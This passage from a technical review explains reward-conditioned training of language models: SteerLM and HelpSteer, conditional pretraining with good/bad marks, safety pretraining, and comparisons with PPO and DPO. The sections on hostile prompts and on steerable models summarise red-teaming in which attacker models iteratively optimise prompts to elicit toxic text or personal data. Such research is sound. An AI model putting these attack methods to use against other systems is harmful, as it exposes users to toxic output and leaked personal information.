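- **Complexity:** how much expertise and sophisticated language it contains.
- **Verbosity:** how much detail it goes into.

The last four together account for 73 per cent of the variation in helpfulness.

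Each HelpSteer answer had only one rater. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected fewer answers, 21,362 in total, and had at least three people rate each one. Two more people rated an answer if the first three were far apart on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. Together with the contractor, they threw away about half the ratings. The answers came from a much wider range of models than HelpSteer's. Some of these models were trained with SteerLM, and the researchers prompted them with random scores to get a variety of styles.

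The table shows how well the HelpSteer2 raters agreed (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and how closely each attribute correlates with helpfulness in the two collections.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Final agreement | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
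| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Agreement rose partly because of clearer guidelines and better checks, and partly because removing ratings that disagree automatically raises agreement. Coherence is a special case because nearly every answer was coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so the raters had few real differences to agree on.

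Attribute scores are harder to set separately when they are correlated in the training data. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores are almost the same, so few answers are high on one and low on the other, and the model gets little training in producing that combination. Verbosity is nearly independent of helpfulness, so the data include good answers of every length, which also helps the predictor learn that a long answer isn't necessarily a good one.

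The HelpSteer team also replaced the predictor, which wrote the scores as text, with one that has an extra layer to output a number for each attribute. They trained it to minimise the squared error and found that it worked better. Its scores are meant to be comparable between prompts, unlike those of a reward model trained on comparisons, so that a requested score means the same thing for every prompt.

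The careful checking improved the predictor. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8 per cent after training on HelpSteer2. The same model scored 79.1 per cent when trained on Open Assistant and 66.1 per cent when trained on the original HelpSteer, which has more answers than HelpSteer2.

In both projects, the rated answers trained only the predictor, which then labelled other conversations for training the chat model. In the first project these conversations came from Open Assistant, and the scores raised a Llama 2 model from 6.29 to 7.54 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Leaving out any one of the five HelpSteer attributes lowered the result to between 6.92 and 7.17. Leaving out all five gave 6.90, hardly worse than leaving out correctness alone,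 so the attributes overlap considerably. Length is a confound here too, because the researchers requested the highest verbosity and the answers were twice as long as those of the model without scores.

The HelpSteer2 paper provides a better test of the labels' effect because it uses two sets of conversations. On Open Assistant, which mixes good and bad answers, the labels raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44. On Daring Anteater, which was mostly written by strong language models, they raised it from 7.96 to 8.17, and the answers became slightly shorter. Wang and colleagues also attribute the smaller gain to the second set's more even quality. This supports the same reading of the first ablation, that labels help most when the data vary most in quality.

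### SteerLM 2.0

The original method trains on answers that already have scores, and it never penalises the model for writing an answer that misses the requested scores. Step 4 scores the model's own answers, but it relabels any that miss with the scores they actually received instead of correcting them. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues propose SteerLM 2.0 to address this.

They begin by defining a model that follows its request perfectly. Given a prompt x and requested scores a, it should write the answer y with probability

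P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

which is the same reweighting by Bayes' rule as for a requested return. P(y | x) comes from an ordinary SFT model that receives no scores. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the answer earns the requested scores.

The reward model doesn't supply that probability directly. It outputs a single number for each attribute, such as 3.5 for helpfulness, and the formula needs the chance that the score is a 4. The researchers get it from a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose position and width they can set. They divide the predicted score by 4 to get r, and use the parameters

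α = 24r and β = 24 − α

The prediction is converted into probabilities using a beta distribution centred on the predicted score. The distribution's two parameters sum to 24, a total chosen so that the width of the curve matches the spread of the human ratings. The range is divided into one interval for each whole score, and the area under the curve in an interval is the probability of that score. If the intervals meet halfway between whole scores, a prediction of 3.5 gives a 56 per cent chance of a 4, and a prediction of 3.0 gives a 6 per cent chance.

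Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so the method approaches the target through samples. The original SteerLM model, Q′, writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and each answer gets a weight:

wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

Dividing by Q′ corrects for how often the original model writes the answer anyway. The new model, Q, starts as a copy of Q′, and its own ratio is bᵢ = Q(yᵢ | a, x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x). After scaling the ten weights and the ten ratios so that each set adds up to 1, the gradient of the loss is

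∇L ≈ − Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − b′ᵢ) · ∇ log Q(yᵢ | a, x)

Training makes an answer more probable if its weight is above its ratio and less probable if its weight is below. Suppose the requested helpfulness is 4, and the ordinary SFT model gives the three wine-stain answers equal probability. The reward model predicts 3.5 for the full instructions, 3.0 for the salt answer and close to 0 for the new shirt. The target is then 91 per cent for the full instructions and 9 per cent for salt. If Q′ gives the three answers probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, its ten samples might contain five, four and one of them. Each copy of the full instructions has a scaled weight of 0.18, each copy of the salt answer 0.02, and the new shirt 0. Every ratio starts at 0.10, so training makes the full instructions more probable and the other two answers less probable. The ratio for the full instructions rises with their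 probability, and the probabilities stop changing once they match the target.

Unlike the original SteerLM, the second version trains the model away from answers that don't fit the request, which makes it more like GRPO. This adds only modest computation, because each answer's weight stays fixed during a round of training. NVIDIA's guide, *SteerLM 2.0*, instructs developers to store the three probabilities used to calculate each weight with the answer before training begins.

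The method depends on the quality of the ten samples. The weights always add up to 1, so they reflect only how the answers compare with each other. If all ten are far from the requested scores, training still pushes the model strongly towards the closest one.

The derivation covers any combination of scores, but Wang and colleagues trained with only one: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Two rounds of training raised the MT Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28, slightly above the team's PPO and DPO models. They derived the new loss to make a model follow different requested scores more closely, but an experiment with one combination couldn't show whether it does.

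### What NVIDIA did next

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024) presents an NVIDIA toolkit that offered SteerLM alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO and a method based on self-play. Data collection was already moving away from absolute scores. The HelpSteer raters had judged each answer on its own, but for HelpSteer2, raters judged the two answers to a prompt one after the other because this made their scores more consistent.

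*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) then released direct comparisons of the same pairs. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, a difference that the five-point scale had not captured. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes. The best model that also used the comparisons scored 94.1. The researchers recommend attribute scores mainly for filtering training data, where a fixed threshold is useful, and comparisons for reinforcement learning. They trained their chat models with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, rather than SteerLM.

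The next collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has comparisons instead of attribute scores. It contains 40,476 of them, from more than 6,400 raters, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages besides English. The raters stated how much better one answer was and explained why in a sentence or two. The researchers used the data to train both ordinary reward models and generative ones, which write out a judgement, and then used reward models for reinforcement learning.

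NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining its *NeMo-Aligner* toolkit in May 2025 and directed users to a new one, NeMo RL, according to a notice on the old toolkit's page. It archived the old code that November. As of December 2026, NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation* lists GRPO, PPO, SFT, DPO, reward models and forms of distillation, in which one model learns from another, but not SteerLM. The closure alone proves little about any one method, because NVIDIA replaced the whole toolkit. SteerLM's omission from the new one is more informative, because NVIDIA kept PPO and DPO.

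The HelpSteer data did move to NeMo RL, as comparisons. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* lists HelpSteer3 as one of two built-in data sets, and the resulting reward model can supply the rewards for GRPO. For DPO, NVIDIA's source code turns each HelpSteer3 comparison into a chosen and a rejected answer and leaves out how strong the preference was. In March 2026, NVIDIA also added GDPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like SteerLM, uses several scores. In GDPO these scores are rewards that the developer balances during training, rather than values that the user requests.

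A developer could still train a SteerLM model with the new software, because step 3 is ordinary SFT with one more line in the prompt. The attribute predictor would have to come from elsewhere, since the guide covers only reward models trained on comparisons. SteerLM 2.0 would also need its own code for the weighted loss.

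## What changes when the labels are used from pretraining on?

SteerLM adds its scores after pretraining, when the model has already learned to imitate whatever its training text contained. A developer can instead put labels into the pretraining text, so that the model learns from the start which writing is good and which is bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* and got cleaner text than when they added the same labels later. Their models had only 124 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

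### A mark on every sentence

A program first scores each segment of the training text, meaning a sentence of prose or a line of code. Segments that reach a cutoff get a "good" mark in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" mark. Both marks are new tokens, much like control codes. The model then trains on everything, with the loss

L = − log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

where xⁱ is a segment and cⁱ is its mark. SteerLM computes no loss on its scores, but here the marks count too, so the model also learns to predict which mark comes next. At use, the developer starts the text with a good mark. For prose, Korbak and colleagues also blocked the model from writing either mark itself, since a bad one would change what it wrote next.

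The paper reports that marking segments worked substantially better than marking whole documents, but it doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that unwanted text often makes up only a small part of a document. Suppose a forum page about wine stains contains nine useful sentences and one insult. Marking the whole page bad would also mark the useful advice bad, while marking it good would teach the model that good pages contain the occasional insult. If each sentence is marked separately, only the insult is marked bad. The page also gives the model an example of a good sentence that follows an insult, which is what it has to write when a user's prompt is offensive.

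Research on filtering supports the first part of this explanation, though only by analogy, because the models studied had no labels. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models by removing medical text from their training data. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. It also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed.

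### Labels, filters and weights

Korbak and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and trained each model on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three tasks:

- **Toxicity:** avoid offensive text, as scored by a classifier called Detoxify.
- **Personal information:** avoid names, email addresses, phone numbers and the like. A sentence was good only if a detector found none.
- **Code style:** write Python that follows PEP 8, the language's official style guide.

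"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares training on marked text with standard pretraining and four other methods. Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest to fill the same token budget. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by e^(reward/β), and advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected reward from the actual reward.

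The average toxicity score of text written without a prompt fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011 with the marks. As a rough guide to lost ability, the researchers also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model. No other method beat the marks on both measures in any task. Filtering came closest and produced the cleanest code, but it lost the most ability on the personal information and code tasks.

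The two weighted methods barely improved on standard pretraining, probably because they gave bad text too much weight. On toxicity, the reward is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, and β was 1 for reward-weighted regression. A sentence that is certainly toxic therefore counts 37 per cent as much as a clean one, so the model keeps learning to write it. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a great deal but did little for the other two tasks.

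To test what the models had learned about language, the researchers fine-tuned them on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of text-understanding tests. The table gives the average scores.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Good and bad marks | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
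| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The marks hardly reduced performance here, and the marked models were slightly better than the standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage. The exception was HumanEval, which tests whether generated code works. On that test, the marked model did worse than the standard one and no better than filtering or the weighted methods.

### Hostile prompts

The researchers then had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Over ten rounds, it saw examples of the prompts that had worked best and wrote more like them. On toxicity and personal information, the marked models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than the standard models'. Unlikelihood training resisted these prompts best on toxicity and worst on personal information. Every method's score was still rising after the tenth round, so more persistent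 attackers would probably have done better.

Some prompts also caused failures much more severe than the averages suggest. On the most effective toxic prompt, the standard model's average score was 0.96 and the marked model's was 0.16. On the worst prompt for personal information, however, the marked model scored worse than the standard one, at 0.058 against 0.036. That prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which was so easy to continue that the marked model did so despite the good mark.

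### Early labels against late labels

In their most important experiment, Korbak and colleagues tested whether the labels need to be there from the beginning. They took standard models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training and used the labels for the remaining 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens (approximately), respectively, so all the models trained on the same total amount of text. They also tried the other methods at this late stage.

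On all three tasks, the model trained with labels from the start of pretraining did better than every model that got them only in fine-tuning. It wrote 1.3 detected items of personal information per thousand characters. The best fine-tuned models wrote 1.8 after 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning and 2.3 after 330 million (the paper prints 3.3 billion, apparently by mistake). Using labels from the start also helped against hostile prompts. It took ten rounds of attacks to raise that model's score to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one.

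The early model saw two to ten times as many labels as the late models, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels' timing from that of their number. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the result depends closely on the quantity of feedback. The late models also had to learn two new tokens, which made their output worse for the first 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shorter run. On the other hand, even that run used 330 million tokens, a tenth of the whole budget, while fine-tuning usually gets less than 2 per cent.

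The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out of the comparison because their results were worse than with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore can't show that using labels from pretraining on beats well-tuned PPO. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, writes more cautiously that feedback from the start "tends to be more effective" than feedback used only during supervised fine-tuning.

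### Marking only the harmful text

Labeling all the pretraining data may not be necessary. Korbak and colleagues note, without giving figures, that the developers of PaLM 2, a Google language model released in 2023, got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the data.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data in which they marked only the unsafe text. They inserted a warning token at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5 per cent of its length. To generate text, the program keeps several possible continuations, discards the half after which the model is most likely to write the warning token, and continues with the most fluent of the rest. The label therefore works as a detector built into the model, and nobody requests a label during generation.

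Besides adding the warning token, the researchers rewrote unsafe web pages as educational text, turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added articles on why such requests are wrong. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to undo safety training.

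| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens and search added | 8.4% |
| Standard pretraining, warning tokens only in fine-tuning | about 30% |

Training only on safe text made the results worse, which supports keeping bad examples and labelling them. Maini and colleagues compare the last two rows and conclude that the tokens must be used from pretraining on. But the 8.4 per cent appears to come from the full recipe, and the rewritten data had already cut the rate to 20.0. Early tokens and the search together then cut it by about 12 points, while late tokens cut the rate for raw text by about 9. The advantage of early labelling is probably much smaller than the gap of more than 20 points between the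 two rows.

Changing the data without using the tokens barely affected the average score on standard benchmarks, which was 42.9 per cent compared with 42.8 for raw text. The main drawbacks are the extra work during each search and the data preparation, which included generating 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe and model size, trained on 600 billion tokens, and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. Introducing it at the start usually gave the safest model when the search was used, but a delay often worked better with ordinary sampling, which ignores the warning token. A delay also helped the search withstand automatically optimised attack prompts.

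These results contradict Korbak and colleagues less than they seem to. Before the safety data was introduced, Sam and colleagues' models trained only on safe text, so they had little unsafe behavior to unlearn, whereas Korbak's late models had been imitating toxic text the whole time. The newer experiment also changes several things at once, because starting earlier means more rewritten text and refusals as well as more warning tokens. It does suggest that early labels help with detection, since a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity separated safe from unsafe text best when the tokens were there from the beginning.

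### Hundreds of labels at once

Labelling pretraining text as good or bad commits the developer to one idea of quality before an expensive training run begins. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to let users choose after training. They labelled pretraining text with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. After discarding unclear features and merging similar ones, they had 844 labels. Each segment of about 256 tokens came with a list of some labels that applied to it and some that didn't.

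The main model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters and reads the labels through a separate network. The part that writes text can use the labels but can't change them, so a hostile prompt has no direct way to overwrite a request. The researchers also spliced different documents together, which made the text harder to predict from what came before and forced the model to rely on the labels. When a user makes no request, the model predicts the labels for the next segment and follows them.

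In the experiments, models had to work a given concept into their answers while an attacker added text to the prompt to stop them. Against an attack that used a language model to improve the added text step by step, Mancelle-3B kept 92 per cent of its original score for expressing the concept. Two stronger open models of similar size, which were given the concept only as an instruction in the prompt, kept 26 and 19 per cent.

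For a comparison with late labelling, Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, to follow a list of the same labels in its prompt, as in SteerLM. It followed requests less strongly than Mancelle-3B and kept 73 per cent of its score under the same attack. A version fine-tuned to follow written instructions instead did better than Mancelle-3B without an attack, and kept 85 per cent of its score under attack. The gap widened when attackers could optimise the model's numerical input directly, with both versions of Pythia keeping at most 42 per cent and Mancelle-3B at least 81 per cent.

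Mancelle-3B differs from Pythia in its data and design as well as in the timing of its labels. A smaller experiment compared a 400-million-parameter Mancelle with an ordinary model of about the same size, trained on the same data. On a scale from 0 to 2, Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after the attacks, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with any steering method. The data is therefore unlikely to explain Mancelle's robustness, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that robustness comes from early labels and how much from the separate network.

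The extra control came with some loss of ability. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the fine-tuned Pythia scored 38.6. The researchers blame repetition, since they trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times to reduce labelling. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing power as the pretraining. Labelling text as simply good or bad takes far less, because a small classifier can do it.

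### Does the small-model result hold at larger scale?

None of these later projects repeats Korbak's comparison on a larger model while changing only when the labels are introduced. The largest models in the safety experiments have 3 billion parameters. Labels in pretraining have helped much larger models, but that work aimed to improve ability rather than safety. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate whole documents on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put a label from "low" to "high", or in some experiments a short written critique, in front of each document.

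A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks when its training data was labelled and 43.1 when it wasn't. The researchers also tested the unlabelled model with the same prefixes, so a better prompt alone doesn't explain the gain. Ordinary training needed up to 2.8 times as much computation to reach the same scores, even after counting the computation used for labelling. Labelling only the mathematics and code, about 15 per cent of the data, worked as well on average as labelling everything.

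Whole-document labels were enough here, perhaps because expertise and accuracy run through a document more evenly than insults do.

Cui and colleagues then added labels very late in pretraining. They took a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on mathematics or code. The table shows the resulting models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and on HumanEval.

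| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 43.8 |
| Further training, no labels | 77.9 | 55.2 |
| Further training, labels | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Further training, no labels | 78.3 | 59.7 |
| Further training, labels | 87.5 | 70.0 |

The labels helped in all four comparisons. At 18 trillion tokens, though, the further training made the model worse at school mathematics, and the labels only made the decline smaller. On a second programming test, however, the labelled 18-trillion-token model scored 4.7 points below the unlabelled one.

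In supervised fine-tuning, the same labels added only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues attribute the small gain to the fine-tuning data, which people have already selected for quality, leaving fewer differences for the labels to mark. SteerLM's scores also helped less on conversations of similar quality. Some of the advantage of early labels may therefore come from the mixed quality of pretraining text rather than from their timing.

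## How does it compare in quality with training on preferences?

Most comparisons so far have been with plain imitation, which any method that uses the scores ought to beat. On general chat questions, reward-conditioned models have done about as well as models trained with PPO or DPO, which also learn from scores or comparisons. But only a handful of experiments support this, and most come from NVIDIA, which developed SteerLM.

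### What each method aims for

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. It gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the best answer is also the rarest. Reward conditioning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both reweight these probabilities, but by different factors:

conditioning: new probability ∝ old probability · P(label | answer)

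KL-penalised training: new probability ∝ old probability · e^(reward/β)

Suppose the label is "good" and the reward is the chance that a rater calls the answer good. Three answers have original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Conditioning on "good" multiplies each probability by its reward, which gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. KL-penalised training with β at 0.25 multiplies the original probabilities by 1, 7.4 and 54.6 instead, which gives about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 after rescaling.

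The table also shows other labels and other values of β. The bands come from a large pool of the model's answers to this question, ranked as in Quark.

| Target | Reward 0 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Conditioning on the top half | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Conditioning on "good" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Conditioning on the top fifth | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
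| Conditioning on a score of exactly 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A finer label therefore has much the same effect as a smaller β. Conditioning on a label can multiply an answer's probability by at most one divided by the label's frequency. A quarter of this model's answers are labeled "good", so the best answer's probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.4. A rarer label allows a larger shift but leaves fewer examples to learn from. The drawback of a small β is that the model follows the reward model's mistakes more closely.

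The two targets can also be identical. In *BRAIn*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) prove this for the usual kind of reward model, which learns from comparisons. They assume the chance of a "good" label is proportional to e^(reward/β). Conditioning on "good" then gives exactly PPO's target distribution. In the example with β at 0.25, raters would have to call the best answer good about 7 times as often as the middle one and 55 times as often as the worst. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the penalised method in similar terms, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

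### How the training differs

Even with the same target, the methods approach it differently. If Z is the constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to one, the quantity that PPO maximises is

average reward − β · KL(model ‖ original) = β · log Z − β · KL(model ‖ target)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of this result. Z doesn't depend on the model, so maximising the left side means bringing the last divergence to zero. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled answers minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(target ‖ model). Both divergences reach zero when the model matches the target exactly, but a real model usually doesn't. PPO's version mainly penalises answers that are rare under the target, so the model can drop some good answers with little penalty. The supervised version penalises the model for missing any answer in the data, which tends to preserve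 variety along with some weaker answers.

The order also determines where the training text comes from. PPO has to sample from the current model, while supervised fine-tuning can use answers that were already written. The "original model" in the conditioning formula therefore stands for whoever wrote those answers, such as Open Assistant's volunteers.

The training procedure can greatly affect quality, as Pandey and colleagues found with their own method. They trained an ordinary model, with no score in its input, to match the distribution that conditioning on "good" would produce. For each prompt, the method samples 32 answers and updates the model as SteerLM 2.0 does. On a dialogue task, the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the reference answers 95 per cent of the time. Without the correction that lets training lower the probability of some answers, this fell to 58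 per cent.

Pandey and colleagues' method beat the reference answers 74 per cent of the time on dialogue and 65 per cent on summaries, compared with 67 and 60 per cent for DPO. A separate language model was the judge. Most of the dialogue gain over DPO came from comparing all 32 answers at once instead of splitting them into pairs. The experiments didn't include PPO.

### The HelpSteer2 comparison

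The HelpSteer2 paper has the closest comparison of reward conditioning with both PPO and DPO. Wang and colleagues trained every model from Llama 3 70B and used the same reward model for SteerLM, PPO and the second round of DPO. PPO and DPO training both started from the SFT model in the first row of the table.

| Training | MT Bench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
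| SFT | 7.96 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 60.3 |
| DPO on human ratings | 8.04 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 63.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 42.5 | 29.2 | 63.3 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 33.2 | 56.3 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 | 31.1 | 59.2 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 39.1 | 29.9 | 59.1 |

Arena Hard consists mostly of coding problems that require a lot of knowledge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has simpler requests and corrects for answer length. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can tell true statements from false ones.

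SteerLM 2.0 leads on MT Bench, DPO on Arena Hard and TruthfulQA, and PPO on AlpacaEval. Many of these leads are within the margin of error. The 95 per cent intervals on Arena Hard extend 2 to 3 points either way, so even iterative DPO's interval overlaps with those of SFT and SteerLM 2.0. AlpacaEval's standard errors are about 1.4 points, so PPO's lead over SFT is meaningless and its lead of about 3 points over SteerLM 2.0 is uncertain. The paper gives no error range for MT Bench, which has only 80 two-part questions. The researchers also used MT Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep.

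The methods also used different amounts of data. PPO trained on about 8,000 answers, in 64 steps of 128. SteerLM 2.0 used 400,000 over its two rounds. Iterative DPO sampled 200,000 and kept the best and worst for each prompt. More training might have helped PPO, or it might have made the model exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation for each method's strength, but their own results cast doubt on most of these explanations. They attribute SteerLM 2.0's MT Bench score to its training on ten similar answers at once, which should help with prompts that contain several requirements. But the original SteerLM, which has no such step, had already gained 0.21 points over SFT, and SteerLM 2.0 added only 0.11 more.

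For DPO, the researchers point out that helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly coincide in HelpSteer2, so training on its pairs teaches the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. But correctness also had the largest weight in PPO's reward, and SteerLM 2.0 was conditioned on the top correctness score, yet neither clearly improved on SFT in Arena Hard or TruthfulQA. Nearly all of DPO's gain on these tests came before the researchers added pairs scored by the reward model, so DPO may have benefited from using the raters' scores directly.

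They suspect that PPO did poorly on TruthfulQA because HelpSteer2 has few multiple-choice questions. But DPO gained about three points on TruthfulQA after training on the same dataset, so this can't be the whole reason.

The choice of conversations mattered more than the choice of method. Moving from Open Assistant to Daring Anteater raised the SFT model's MT Bench score by 1.21 points, while the best method added 0.32.

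### Two earlier comparisons

Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) had also compared the methods in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, training one smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in several ways. Their version of reward conditioning puts a single number, the reward model's score, before the answer. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 10 on two sets of 80 prompts.

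| Training | Vicuna | MT Bench | Average | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Reward conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditioning and PPO performed almost equally well on average, and each did better on one set. Human reviewers also found them about equal. Neither the reviewers nor GPT-4 were told to check whether the answers were true, so the comparison mostly concerns content, clarity and tone. Conditioning worked with a requested score of 5, which was near or beyond the edge of the training data, where most answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5.

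Filtering and reward weighting did worse than SFT in GPT-4's evaluations, but the settings may partly explain this. The filter was lenient, keeping every answer with an above-average score. With weighting, an answer that scored 2.5 counted only 2.7 times as much as one that scored −2.5. The data also included the rejected answers from preference pairs, so the model still learned from many poor answers. Korbak and colleagues' weighted methods had a similar weakness in pretraining.

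In the original HelpSteer experiments, SteerLM seemed to win more clearly. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B models and reported MT Bench scores of 7.54 for SteerLM, 7.21 for PPO and 6.94 to 6.98 for two DPO models. Twelve volunteers ranked answers to the first part of each question and preferred SteerLM to PPO in 63 per cent of comparisons.

But SteerLM was trained on the new HelpSteer ratings, while PPO was trained on Anthropic's older comparisons. SteerLM's answers were also over 40 per cent longer than PPO's. A fairer comparison is between SteerLM without the HelpSteer attributes, which scored 6.90, and DPO trained on Open Assistant's preferences, which scored 6.98. Both used Open Assistant's judgements, and their answers were about the same length. Much of SteerLM's lead therefore probably came from better ratings.

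### Filtering and weighting the answers

Filtering and reward weighting use the same scored answers as conditioning but leave the score out of the input. With perfect training, they can have the same targets as conditioning. In the three-answer example, keeping only the answers that scored 1 has the same effect as conditioning on an exact score of 1. Weighting each answer's loss by its reward gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, the same as conditioning on "good". With conditioning, one model also learns the other labels, so users can request them.

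Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, use weighting to train models that answer questions over several turns. Their method maximises

J = average over recorded conversations of (reward · log π(conversation))

where π is the probability that the new model gives the conversation. Apart from a constant, J is a lower bound on the new model's average reward. To see why, let u be the new model's probability for a conversation divided by the old one's. The conversation contributes reward · u to the true average. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, replacing it with that expression gives an underestimate. The two agree when the model hasn't changed. If it makes a conversation seven times as likely, however, the true factor is 7 and the bound's factor is only 2.9. Training on the bound therefore gives the model too little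 credit for large improvements.

A second version, SWiFt, standardises the rewards for each question much as GRPO does, so training pushes the model away from conversations with below-average rewards.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of questions, with and without asking it to write out its reasoning. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 experiments. On ARC, a science test, the model trained with SWiFt answered 80 per cent of questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 70 per cent for filtering and 65 per cent for DPO. Without the written reasoning, filtering scored 80 per cent, SWiFt 78 per cent and DPO about 64 per cent.

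The paper left out PPO and GRPO, partly because, it says, these methods need a reward model that scores individual tokens. But GRPO can use one score for the whole answer, so it would have been a useful comparison.

### Learning from wrong answers with RIFT

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, combine weighting with a limit on how hard training can push against a wrong answer. Multiplying the usual loss by a negative reward is unstable, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model can keep reducing the loss by making a wrong answer still less likely. RIFT replaces the logarithm with the probability itself:

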